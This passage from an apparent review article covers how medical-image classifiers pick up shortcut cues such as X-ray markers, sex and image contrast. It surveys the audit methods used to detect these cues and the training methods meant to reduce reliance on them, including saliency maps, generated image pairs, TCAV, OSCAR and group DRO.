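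The confounding was also complete in a second dataset, because no source supplied both positive and negative images. It looked safer because both halves came from the same region of Spain, but the 1,596 positives came from several hospitals, and the 96,270 negatives came from a single hospital and were collected over a different period.

| Trained on | Internal AUC | External AUC (tested on the other dataset) |
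|---|---|---|
| Publication and NIH images | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish images | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60%. The team tried six further networks, including three that others had designed for COVID-19. Their AUCs were between 0.95 and 1.00 internally and between 0.57 and 0.80 externally, and simpler models did no better.

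The drop could have occurred because "positive" meant something different in the Spanish data. Journals tend to print striking examples, whereas many of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test and perhaps nothing visible on the X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. A network trained on these labels had an external AUC of 0.74 instead of 0.70, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The difference in meaning therefore explains little of the drop.

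### Saliency maps and generated images

A poor external score doesn't show which cue a model relies on. To find candidates, the team first made *saliency maps*, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares an X-ray with many negative X-rays. For each pair, it blends the two images in varying proportions and measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the output. It multiplies that sensitivity by the difference between the two images at that pixel, then averages the results.

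The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, the corners of the image, the diaphragm, and arrows that authors had drawn on published figures. Earlier COVID-19 studies had typically shown one to three saliency maps each and reported no shortcut. Such maps are unreliable for finding a cue that nobody suspects, but here they gave the team specific regions to test.

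The second method used a CycleGAN, a set of networks trained against one another, to examine the datasets rather than the trained classifiers. One network alters negative X-rays to look positive and another does the reverse, while two more are trained to tell the altered images from real ones. An image altered in one direction and then back again must also roughly match the original, which discourages needless changes.

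The generated images had cloudier or clearer lungs, consistent with real disease, but also different letter markers and border brightness. When the team gave the altered images to the original COVID-19 classifiers, the AUC fell from about 0.99 to 0.14 for one dataset and 0.11 for the other, so the classifiers were responding to something the CycleGAN had changed. But each generated image changed the lungs, letter markers and borders together, so the team couldn't tell from this result which of them mattered.

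### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays by hand to separate the cues. They swapped the letter markers between a positive and a negative image and recorded the change in the network's *log odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19. A log odds of 0 means a predicted probability of 50%, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

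| Image | Before the swap | After the swap | Change | Probability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 10.00 | 4.37 | −5.63 | 99.995% to 98.7% |
| Negative | −13.86 | −0.01 | +13.85 | one in a million to 49.8% |

Pasting any patch into an X-ray leaves edges and hides what was underneath, and a network might react to those changes alone. The team therefore repeated the exchange with 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that no random patch lowered the positive image's score more than the marker did, and that four raised the negative image's score more than the marker did. They then repeated the experiment on ten positive and ten negative X-rays, and in all 20, swapping the marker had a larger effect than swapping a random patch did on average.

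The saliency maps also pointed to the shoulders, which tended to sit at the top edge of the picture in positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. When the team copied the shoulders of a negative image into that same image's top corners, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose more than 600-fold (about 6.5 in log odds), though the predicted probability was still less than 1%. In all 20 X-rays of a follow-up sample, the effect was again larger than that of the average random patch.

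These experiments show that the letters and the position of the shoulders affect the output. Researchers also need medical knowledge to call either one spurious, because replacing a patch of diseased lung would change the score too. The size of a change also doesn't measure how much of the network's accuracy depends on that cue. The network still gave the positive image a probability of nearly 99% without its marker, so other features must have been enough to classify it.

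A null result is harder to interpret. Suppose a network raises an alarm if it finds either a certain marker or a certain kind of border, and an image has both. Removing the marker alone doesn't change the output, and neither does replacing the border alone, even though these are the only features the network uses. Only removing both would show that the network depends on them.

### Cropping, surviving cues and better negatives

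DeGrave's team cropped every X-ray to its central 75%, which cut off the letter markers, and trained new networks on the cropped images, but external performance did not improve. The swap experiment had already shown that networks used the markers when they were available, so the new networks most likely switched to other cues. These may include the size of the lungs in the frame, the position of the shoulder blades and the texture of the image. Zech and colleagues' finding that most regions of an NIH X-ray could identify its source also supports this explanation.

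Some cues still work on images from another hospital, but the direction of the X-ray beam should not. In the first dataset, the beam passed from front to back in 26% of the publication images and 40% of the NIH images. The difference was reversed in the Spanish data, at 58% for the positive source and 5% for the negative one. A network that learned to use beam direction from one dataset would be misled on the other.

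A shortcut based on the patient's sex should still work on the external data, because guessing that men are likelier to have COVID-19 helps a little in both datasets. Women made up 36% of the publication collection and 44% of the NIH images, compared with 43% and 51% in the Spanish data. Aspects of the patient's position that don't depend on the beam also differed in the same way in both datasets. An external AUC of 0.76 may therefore partly reflect shortcuts that happened to transfer.

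DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, but they judged this share rather than measuring it. They retrained the same designs to predict sex and beam direction, and the AUC was at least 0.94 on every internal and external test. These results show that a network could easily learn these cues, but, as with race, they don't prove that the COVID-19 classifiers used them.

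Replacing the negative images worked better than cropping. The team kept the 1,596 positive Spanish images but replaced the 96,270 negatives with 3,086 from the same hospitals and the same period, which made the dataset about one-twentieth of its original size. The network trained on the new dataset had an external AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the old one (p = 0.016, comparing five training runs of each). Its internal AUC was 0.79, so the internal test was no longer misleading about how the network would do elsewhere.

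Both datasets used the same scarce positive cases, so the gain came entirely from the choice of negatives, which are much easier to find. The 96,270 old negatives included no conflicting cases. With the new negatives, any feature shared by a whole hospital or period appeared with both labels.

The team set aside only 10% of the publication collection for testing, about 41 images, so the external AUC depends on few positive patients. That test was also confounded because its positives and negatives still came from different sources, and a network could score higher by using any cue that transferred. The team compared saliency maps for 21 images and judged that the new data had reduced attention to irrelevant regions in 19 of them. In the other two, the network's attention increased to a gas bubble in the stomach and to a medical device.

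### Removing the lungs

Cropping the edges leaves the lungs in place. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) blacked out the lungs in 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, covering either their exact outline or a rectangle around them. In other versions, they blacked out everything except the lungs. They trained one type of network on each version and on the full images.

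Networks given only the part of the image outside the lung rectangle still had an AUC of at least 0.85 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia, so that part contains information about the diagnosis.

To find out whether a network trained on full images uses that information, Sourget and colleagues tested it on the altered images. Its AUC for effusion was 0.86 with the lungs blacked out, 0.47 (no better than guessing) with only the lungs visible, and 0.91 with only a rectangle around the lungs visible. Pleural fluid collects outside the lung tissue, so cropping to the exact outline of the lungs may remove part of the disease itself. The rectangle also includes the heart and the space between the lungs. The score of 0.47 is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, but the 0.86 without lungs is harder to explain by signs of disease.

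The team also asked a radiology resident to read 75 of the images. In the versions without lungs, the resident found two of the 35 conditions present. One was an enlarged heart, which is still visible without the lungs. This supports the view that the network relied on something other than the usual medical signs, though the evidence comes from one reader who wasn't told the direction of the X-ray beam.

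The outline of a mask can become a cue. An exact lung mask preserves the shape of the lungs even after their contents are removed, and some diseases change that shape. Sourget and colleagues added the rectangles partly for this reason. They found a subtler version of the problem in photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors check these photographs for signs of glaucoma in the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Each network below was tested on the same version of the images it was trained on.

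| Visible part of the eye | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.68 |
| Disc only, exact outline | 0.78 |
| Disc only, rectangle | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc, exact outline | 0.58 |
| Everything except a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |

In these results, performance depends on the part of the image that doctors examine. The team then enlarged the masks for the glaucoma images only. For the network trained on exact disc outlines, the smallest enlargement they tried raised the AUC to 1.0. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the size of the pale cup at the centre relative to the disc, and the size of the disc alone isn't a sign of the disease. The network may therefore have used the correct region but relied on the disc's size, which neither a saliency map nor a simple masking test would reveal.

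The experimenters created the perfect score by enlarging the masks of only one class, so that mask size alone identified the label in every test image. The result proves that the network responds to mask size, but it doesn't measure how much the network gained from disc size in the unaltered data.

### Auditing skin-cancer systems with generated pairs

Masking suits cues with a definite location, but the colour or lighting of a skin photograph affects every pixel. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined such cues in five systems for recognising melanoma: two smartphone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), two academic systems (DeepDerm and ModelDerm), and a network modelled on the winner of a public competition.

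For each system, the team trained a generator to turn a photograph into two versions, one that the system would call benign and one it would call malignant. The versions had to look realistic, stay close to the original and receive the intended prediction. An existing technique did this, but it could also alter details that had no effect on the system's prediction. The team changed the training to discourage such alterations, because a dermatologist comparing the two versions might otherwise attribute the change in prediction to an irrelevant difference.

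The researchers discarded pairs that had visible flaws or didn't produce the intended predictions. Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of pairs in random order, without knowing which version the system had classified as malignant, and recorded what differed. This step turns a difference between pixels into a medical description, such as "more colours in the lesion", and takes a lot of expert time. It doesn't require a correct diagnosis for each photograph, because the aim is only to find what changes the system's answer.

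For all five systems, the most frequent difference was darker pigment in the lesion. The systems nearly always treated darker pigment as a warning sign, as dermatologists do. The exception was ModelDerm on magnified images, which were not in its training data. One of Scanoma's false alarms was a benign lesion with dark, irregular pigment, which the dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied.

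The findings about surrounding skin were less reassuring. Brown spots near the lesion made some systems favour melanoma and others a benign diagnosis. Such spots may indicate sun damage, a real risk factor, so it isn't clear that a system should ignore them. Hair usually went with benign predictions in magnified images but sometimes with malignant ones in ordinary photographs. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist and senior author of the audit, suggests that a training set might have contained unusually many melanomas on hairy skin. Nobody outside the companies could check this for the two apps because their training data were unknown.

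Pinker skin also affected most of the systems, and the team could test this without a generator. They shifted the colour of 20,260 magnified images by a simple formula and recorded how each system's output changed. As the images became pinker, DeepDerm moved towards "benign" and Scanoma towards "malignant", as in the generated pairs. The formula changes only colour, so this is stronger evidence than the pairs alone. The result also means a different camera setting could alter a diagnosis.

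The same check failed for brightness. Some malignant versions had darker skin all over, most often those made for the competition-style network. DeGrave says this could reflect either dim lighting or a dark skin tone, and that the results of editing brightness varied by method. The distinction matters because earlier work had found that such systems perform worse on dark skin, but no available edit changed only skin tone.

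How often a difference appears in the pairs doesn't show how strongly it affects a system, because a generator may tend to make changes that are easy to draw, and dermatologists may overlook a faint change with a large effect. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes similar work at Google that combined generated images with expert review.

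### Adding a disease to an X-ray

A generator trained against one system finds whatever changes that system's answer. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) instead edits chest X-rays to follow a written instruction, such as a request to add a mass to the right lung. It combines two existing models, a public image editor and a chest X-ray generator trained on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection. The tool partly covers a real X-ray with random noise, then removes the noise in a way that fits the instruction, so the result keeps most of the patient's anatomy.

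The cue, other findings in the same image, was also new. Many chest X-ray models predict a dozen or more findings at once, and very ill patients often have several, so a model can raise its score for pneumonia when the image shows an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs. Cooke and colleagues took X-rays with no reported findings, added one finding at a time and recorded how a model's predictions for the others changed.

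All four models tested raised their predictions for findings that the edits were not meant to add. ElixrB was especially prone to predict pneumonia and fluid in the lungs. Its scores for these rose by 58 to 75 percentile points, so a typical edited X-ray moved most of the way up the model's ranking of patients. Ark+ had the smallest effects overall, but adding a lung mass still raised all its other predictions by 20 to 58 points.

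These results depend on the edit adding only what the instruction asked for. Two radiologists, one still in training, checked 800 edited images and judged 93% realistic. For six of the eight findings, the requested change was present in 89% to 99% of cases. The team dropped the other two findings, emphysema and small nodules, partly because the tool added them less reliably.

The readers also found an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images for most of the other requests, and in 92% of the images where the request was for fluid in the lungs. A model that raises its score for an enlarged heart on such an image may be right to do so. The tool may have learned the same correlation it was meant to expose, because its training data came from a hospital where these findings often occur together.

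The unwanted enlarged hearts probably don't explain all of the score changes. Cooke and colleagues report median changes, and if only 35% of the images for a given request show an enlarged heart, the median can't rise much unless scores also rise on images without one. An enlarged heart also wouldn't explain a higher score for hernia unless the model connected the two, which would itself be a shortcut. But the sizes of the effects are uncertain, and Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may include changes too faint for a person to see. A control like the random patches in the COVID-19 study would be to ask the editor for a normal image from each X-ray and subtract any resulting score change from the measured effects.

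Cooke and colleagues also trained a model on NIH X-rays together with edited versions and compared it with a public model trained on NIH X-rays alone. On NIH test images, the AUC rose from 0.678 to 0.746 for pneumonia and from 0.82 to 0.922 for hernia. On PadChest, the AUC rose for five of the six findings and fell slightly for lung masses, from 0.841 to 0.833. Adding a finding to an image also had much less effect on the new model's other predictions.

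However, the new model had a different bias. It tended to underestimate a second finding when a first was present, because every edited training image was meant to contain exactly one added finding. This error could matter most for very ill patients.

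## Planted cues: do detection methods find what nobody suspects?

Editing images can only test cues that somebody has already thought of. To learn whether a method can reveal an unsuspected cue, researchers need a model with a known shortcut and an auditor who doesn't know about it. They add an artificial cue to the training images of one class, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check what the method shows.

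In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used this design on three tasks: estimating bone age from children's hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, the cue marked children who had not reached puberty.

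To confirm that a model used a planted cue, the researchers added the cue to images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to other classes. They then counted how many images switched to the cue's class. They considered a model reliant on the cue if more than 85% switched, and clean if, for every cue, fewer than 10% switched.

### Saliency maps, concepts and influential training images

They first tested four kinds of saliency map, measuring how closely each resembled an ideal map that marks only the cue. Their similarity index is close to 0 for two random images and 1 for identical ones, and they treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. These are the results for hand X-rays containing the cue.

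| Type of map | Model relies on tag | Clean model, tag present | Model relies on blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well when the model relied on it, but they also tended to mark it when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for clean models (0.76) than for tag-reliant ones (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it.

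The maps hardly marked the blur. How badly they failed is uncertain, because another part of Adebayo and colleagues' appendix reports much higher scores for blur, between 0.49 and 0.92, in what appears to be the same comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues represented an auditor who doesn't know the cue by comparing the maps of reliant and clean models on images without it. If the maps look alike, they give the auditor no warning. For the tag, the similarity was 0.75 with Guided Backprop but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods. The researchers conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue. The lower figures are hard to interpret, however, because two clean models might also produce different maps, and a difference helps only if the auditor can tell which map comes from the faulty model. The comparison also leaves out an auditor who sees tagged images but doesn't suspect the tag.

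The second family of methods tests whether a model depends on a *concept* that the auditor chooses. In the version tested, TCAV, the auditor supplies example images that contain the concept, and a linear classifier learns to distinguish the model's internal activity on these images from its activity on others. The classifier gives a direction in the internal activity, and TCAV measures whether moving in that direction would raise the score for a class. When the researchers tested for the planted cues themselves, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When they tested only legitimate concepts, such as regions of the hand that a radiologist had marked, the scores did not detectably differ between models that relied on a planted cue and clean models. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps.

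The third family ranks training images by how much each one affects the model's error on a chosen test image. If the test image has a tag and most of the top-ranked training images do too, the auditor has reason to suspect the tag. But the auditor has to choose a tagged test image and notice what the top-ranked images have in common. An auditor who checked only whether those images belonged to the correct class could be misled, because models that relied on the cue did better on this check.

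Adebayo and colleagues also examined ACE, a method that finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried, and it didn't work for stripes or blur.

### The user study

Similarity scores don't show what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned a random group that the classifier might rely on spurious cues. The figures are median ratings.

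| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Reliant model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group rejected the reliant model without a warning, and only the participants who saw TCAV scores rejected it with one. Saliency maps and TCAV scores still had some effect without a warning, since the people who saw them gave the reliant model a median rating one point lower than the clean one. That difference might lead a careful team to investigate further, but the reliant model's rating of 3 was only the midpoint of the scale. The experiment also used dog photographs, so it doesn't show how radiologists would do with X-rays, where they know which features matter.

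### The dispute over the measures

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that the similarity measures have no clear baseline and can't be compared between families of explanation. In a toy task with simple shapes, ideal saliency maps scored between 0.990 and 1.000 and maps of pure noise scored between 0.965 and 0.996, so the measures barely distinguished the two.

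They propose replacing the human auditor with a classifier. For each of three planted cues (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 models that relied on the cue and 100 clean ones. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 models of each kind, then measured its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the explanations carried no usable information. The table gives the range of accuracies across the three cues.

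| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate from saliency maps even when the image lacked the cue and belonged to a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in these maps that a person could use. They conclude that explanations often contain information that people can't perceive about a shortcut.

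This result is compatible with the user study because it concerns a different kind of auditor. The classifier also had an advantage a real auditor would lack, because it learned from 70 models with the same cue it then had to detect. To show that the approach works on an unsuspected cue, researchers would have to train the classifier on some cues and test it on others.

### Classifiers built to be interpretable

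All these methods try to explain an ordinary network after training. *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) also tested Attri-Net, a classifier with the explanation built into its design. For each disease, Attri-Net produces a map of the relevant parts of the image, then uses a simple formula to compute its prediction from that map alone.

The experiment used CheXpert X-rays labelled for an enlarged heart, with a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a dark slanted edge planted in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images. The test images had the same cue in the same proportion. The AUC rose with that proportion and almost reached 1, so the test score did not reveal the shortcut.

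Sun and colleagues measured how much of the cue fell within the 10% of pixels that an explanation marked most strongly, and how much the explanation changed when they removed the cue. Attri-Net gave the best overall results, with an AUC similar to an ordinary network's. SHAP, which estimates how much each patch of an image contributes to the prediction, was the best of the methods for ordinary networks. It found the tag very well but had trouble with the bright lines, probably because a small tag fits inside one patch. Guided Backprop marked the cue about equally often whether or not the network relied on it, which agrees with the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found.

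Both measures used only images whose prediction changed when the researchers added the cue, and an auditor who didn't know the cue couldn't select those images. Sun and colleagues included no human participants. They also tested only one classifier of this type, so the result is weak evidence about interpretable designs in general.

### Confirming a suspicion and producing one

Sun and colleagues see their result as support for Cynthia Rudin's argument that high-stakes fields such as medicine should use models that are interpretable by design. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, want audits of a model's internal parts to be standard before hospitals use a vision transformer, a common type of image network. Such requirements would protect patients from unsuspected cues only if the methods can find cues that nobody already suspects. The models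 that relied on blur would probably have satisfied a rule that only required developers to supply saliency maps. Many developers of COVID-19 models published such maps and reported no shortcut.

An explanation can sometimes lead people to suspect a shortcut. *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* (2024) describes an X-ray of a patient with a broken collarbone. The model predicted a fracture, but its saliency map highlighted the patient's neck brace instead of the break, which was partly outside the image. The DeGrave team's COVID-19 maps similarly highlighted letter markers. In both cases, the cue was a distinct object that viewers knew wasn't a sign of the condition. A blurred background or a slight difference in contrast doesn't give viewers a distinct object to recognise.

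The auditor also has to come across the cue. If it appears in 1% of images, an auditor needs to inspect 299 random saliency maps for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) presents saliency maps suggesting that skin-lesion models were using spurious cues, and predicts that inspection by eye will become impractical for large test sets. Several newer methods therefore summarise whole datasets automatically, though most require the auditor to name the suspected cue first.

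### OSCAR: comparing three models

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for detecting when a model relies on a recorded attribute such as sex. OSCAR compares the model under test with a baseline trained to make the same diagnosis on data where the attribute and the disease are unrelated, and with a model trained to predict the attribute.

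1. The auditor makes a saliency map for every test image with each of the three models.
2. Software divides the maps into regions, ranks the regions by importance in each image, and takes each region's median rank across the test set. This gives one ranking of regions per model.
3. It removes from the other two rankings whatever the baseline's ranking can predict, and correlates what is left.

A high correlation means that the tested model gives more weight than the baseline does to the regions that reveal the attribute. Multiplying the leftover values region by region shows which regions produce the correlation.

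In the X-ray experiment, the disease was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was sex. Of the 10,000 training images, 4,975 showed women with fluid and 4,975 showed men without it, leaving 50 conflicting cases. OSCAR's correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 for another, and it fell towards zero as the researchers added conflicting cases. By contrast, for the first design, a probe for sex had nearly the same AUC on the skewed model (0.924) as on the balanced baseline (0.909). OSCAR therefore responded to a change in the model's reliance on sex that the probe did not detect, even though the signs of sex were spread across the image and hard for a person to see.

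The method needs a lot of labels. The baseline in this experiment used 2,500 images for each combination of sex and disease, so half of its 10,000 images were conflicting cases. With complete confounding, nobody could train such a baseline. An auditor with balanced data can also compare accuracy across the four groups, which revealed the problem here too. OSCAR also locates the cue, but that was of limited use for the X-rays. Reducing the weight of the identified regions raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 21% to 75% for one network design on photographs of faces, but only from 26% to 30% for the same design on X-rays.

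### ShortKit-ML: counting detectors that agree

Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) reason that agreement among detectors is more reliable than any single result, so *ShortKit-ML* combines more than 20 of them. Thirteen need only disease and attribute labels and a model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers in which it summarises images. These thirteen include probes, clustering and comparisons of error rates between groups.

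The researchers planted cues in artificial embeddings by making a few numbers differ between two groups. They ran 12 detectors on these data. Three raised an alarm every time, even when there was no shift. With a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, five detectors raised an alarm, presumably including those three. At 0.8 standard deviations and above, eight did. Requiring at least seven alarms eliminated the false positives, but this rule would miss the shift of 0.2.

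The results on real X-rays are less clear. Six to eight of the 13 detectors raised an alarm for sex on CheXpert, and five or six did on MIMIC-CXR. Without the three unreliable detectors, the counts fall to three to five out of ten on CheXpert and two or three out of ten on MIMIC-CXR. Even these lower counts may be too high, because a fourth detector also raised an alarm on every cue-free dataset when the embeddings had 512 numbers, and the embeddings from at least one of the X-ray models have 768.

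For every model, the detectors that flagged age were the same ones that flagged race. Cajas and colleagues attribute this to thresholds that hide real differences between attributes. Probes flagged sex but missed race, while clustering flagged both, so an auditor who used only probes could miss some of the information in the embeddings. The detectors flag information that is present in a model, but Cajas and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not rely on it.

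### Networks that detect contrast and sharpness

Contrast and sharpness depend on the scanner and its software, and they affect the whole image, so a saliency map can't isolate them. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), Zhang, Griner and colleagues built networks to look for these properties in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it.

Researchers took 46,894 normal X-rays, randomly split them in half, and changed the contrast or sharpness of one half. A network then learned to tell the halves apart. Since none of the patients had a reported disease, it could only do this by using the altered contrast or sharpness.

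Each network, which the researchers call a "shortcut detective", had to pass two tests. First, it had to fail to separate COVID-19 positives from negatives on X-rays where both came from the same hospitals and period, and its AUC was between 0.47 and 0.56. Second, it had to separate the two classes perfectly after the researchers planted the property in one of them, and it did.

The researchers then applied the networks to other COVID-19 collections. On COVIDx, a public collection, the sharpness network separated positive from negative images with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast network with 0.81. On three collections that medical professionals had assembled, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. A diagnostic model trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 internally but 0.57 to 0.61 on those three collections. A model trained on the hospital data from the first test had an AUC of 0.78 internally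 and 0.75 to 0.79 externally.

The check doesn't require a radiologist to label the cue, and normal X-rays are easy to find. It identifies a shortcut available in the data, whether or not a later model uses it. COVIDx may contain other cues, so contrast and sharpness don't necessarily explain the whole drop in performance. The auditor must also suspect a property that software can alter without changing the rest of the image, so the method would be harder to apply to something like a patient's posture.

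### Attention heads that respond to corner text

Muhumuza and Kalenzi instead searched inside a vision transformer. The network divides an image into 196 patches, and each of its 144 *attention heads* assigns a weight to every patch when combining their information. They looked for heads that concentrate their weight on a single patch. On the first X-ray they examined, one head gave 34.6% of its weight to a patch of text in the top-left corner. The highest figure for any other head was 12.4%.

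In 62% of 200 COVID-19 X-rays, this head gave the corner more than twice as much weight as the centre. When the researchers replaced the corner with texture that matched its surroundings, the weight on the lungs rose by 52% in the affected images and hardly changed in the others. They found similar heads in two other transformers. Further training on X-rays did not remove the behaviour, though it used only 200 images.

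Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched off the head in a model trained to diagnose chest diseases. The predicted diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others. Switching off three suspicious heads changed it for 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. They conclude that the network stores the text information in many places, so tests of its output can't reveal the shortcut.

The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the head responds to text but the diagnosis doesn't depend on it. The network in the main experiment was trained only on everyday photographs, so it could not have connected the text with any disease. The researchers could have removed the text from the images and checked whether the diagnosis changed, but they report only the change in attention. The search needs no disease labels. Like reviews of internal features by people or AI systems, it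 can direct an auditor to a feature nobody had considered, but it doesn't establish that the feature is a shortcut.

### Grouping errors and describing them in words

Cajas and colleagues briefly describe error-clustering methods such as GEORGE and Domino. Like the search that separated the chest drains in ChestX-ray14, these methods start without a named cue. They need correct disease labels and a model that makes mistakes. If no test image conflicts with the shortcut, following it causes no errors that could reveal it.

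Clustering saliency maps avoids this dependence on errors. Achara and colleagues cite Lapuschkin and colleagues, who used it to reveal decision strategies that a model applied repeatedly. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a method that starts with images whose explanations or internal activity look unusual. Once an auditor has identified a cue in them, the method builds a concept direction like TCAV's, uses it to find more images with the cue, and refines the direction with those images. The auditor therefore has to recognise the cue in only a few images.

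*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) presents BEE, a method that names suspected cues in words. BEE linked the phrases "chest examination" and "chest radiograph" to the label "no finding" in a classifier that reads the clinical notes in MIMIC-CXR. To check this, the researchers added "chest examination" to every note. The classifier then recognised 2.1% more of the notes labelled "no finding" and 2.2% fewer of the others. The effect is small and concerns text rather than images, but the check needed no new expert labels, because adding the phrase doesn't change the correct answer.

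| Method | What the auditor must already know | Labels needed for the audit | Cues found in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Enough to recognise the cue when a map marks it | None | Tags and other distinct objects; poor on blur |
| Attri-Net | Enough to recognise the cue when a map marks it | Disease labels to train the classifier | Tag, bright lines, slanted edge |
| TCAV | The cue | Example images with and without the cue | Tag and stripes; not blur |
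| Influential training images | Enough to choose a test image with the cue | Disease labels of the training images | Tag, stripes and blur, once the auditor has chosen such an image |
| OSCAR | The attribute | Disease and attribute for every image, with many conflicting cases | Reliance on sex, even where people can't see the signs |
| ShortKit-ML | The attribute | Disease and attribute for every image | Information about an attribute, which the model may not use |
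| Shortcut detectives | The image property | Normal X-rays, and disease labels for the dataset under test | Contrast and sharpness |
| Attention-head search | Nothing at first; an expert must identify what the head responds to | None | Corner text, with no proven effect on diagnosis |
| Clustering of errors | Nothing at first; an expert must interpret the groups | Disease labels, including conflicting cases | Chest drains; missed known subgroups in bone and joint X-rays |
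| BEE | Nothing at first; an expert must judge the phrases | Class labels | Phrases in clinical notes |

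## Experiments on training models not to use the shortcut

Methods for training a model not to use a shortcut found in an audit differ mainly in what developers must already know about the cue. Some require developers to record, for every training image, whether the cue is present. Others require this for only a few images, and some don't require it at all.

Ordinary training minimises the *loss*, a measure of error, averaged over all training images. The marker rule in the invented table performs well on average, although it is wrong for every conflicting case.

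### Cue labels for every image

Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks on the worst group instead of the average. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), divides the training images by disease and cue, which gives four groups in the invented table. It then looks for the model that minimises

max over groups g of (average loss in group g).

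By this standard the marker rule's error is 100% instead of 5.5%.

Group DRO failed at first in large networks. They can fit every training image, so their loss falls to almost zero in all the groups even though they still misclassify new images from some of them. Sagawa and Hashimoto raised worst-group accuracy 10 to 40 percentage points by penalising large weights more strongly or stopping training early. Group DRO therefore depends on the network learning the core feature when it can't memorise the exceptions. Nguyen (2022) warns in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* that group DRO can still overfit small groups.

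*Rebalancing* is simpler. Developers repeat images from the small groups until all groups are the same size, then train as usual. Müller and Berens compared it with *feature disentanglement*, which splits a network's numerical summary of an image into one part for predicting the disease and another for predicting the cue. Training minimises

(disease loss and cue loss) + λ × (dependence between the two parts),

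where λ sets the strength of the penalty. One version measures dependence by distance correlation, which is zero only if the parts are statistically independent. Another estimates mutual information, the amount that one part reveals about the other. An adversarial version keeps a single summary and rewards the network for making the cue hard to predict from it.

On CheXpert X-rays, the disease was fluid around the lungs and the cue was the patient's sex. On eye scans, the disease was drusen (deposits under the retina) and the cue was an artificial image filter. The cue matched the label in 95% of the training images. These are the AUCs on test images with the correlation reversed.

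| Training method | X-rays | Eye scans | Minutes to train on X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 |

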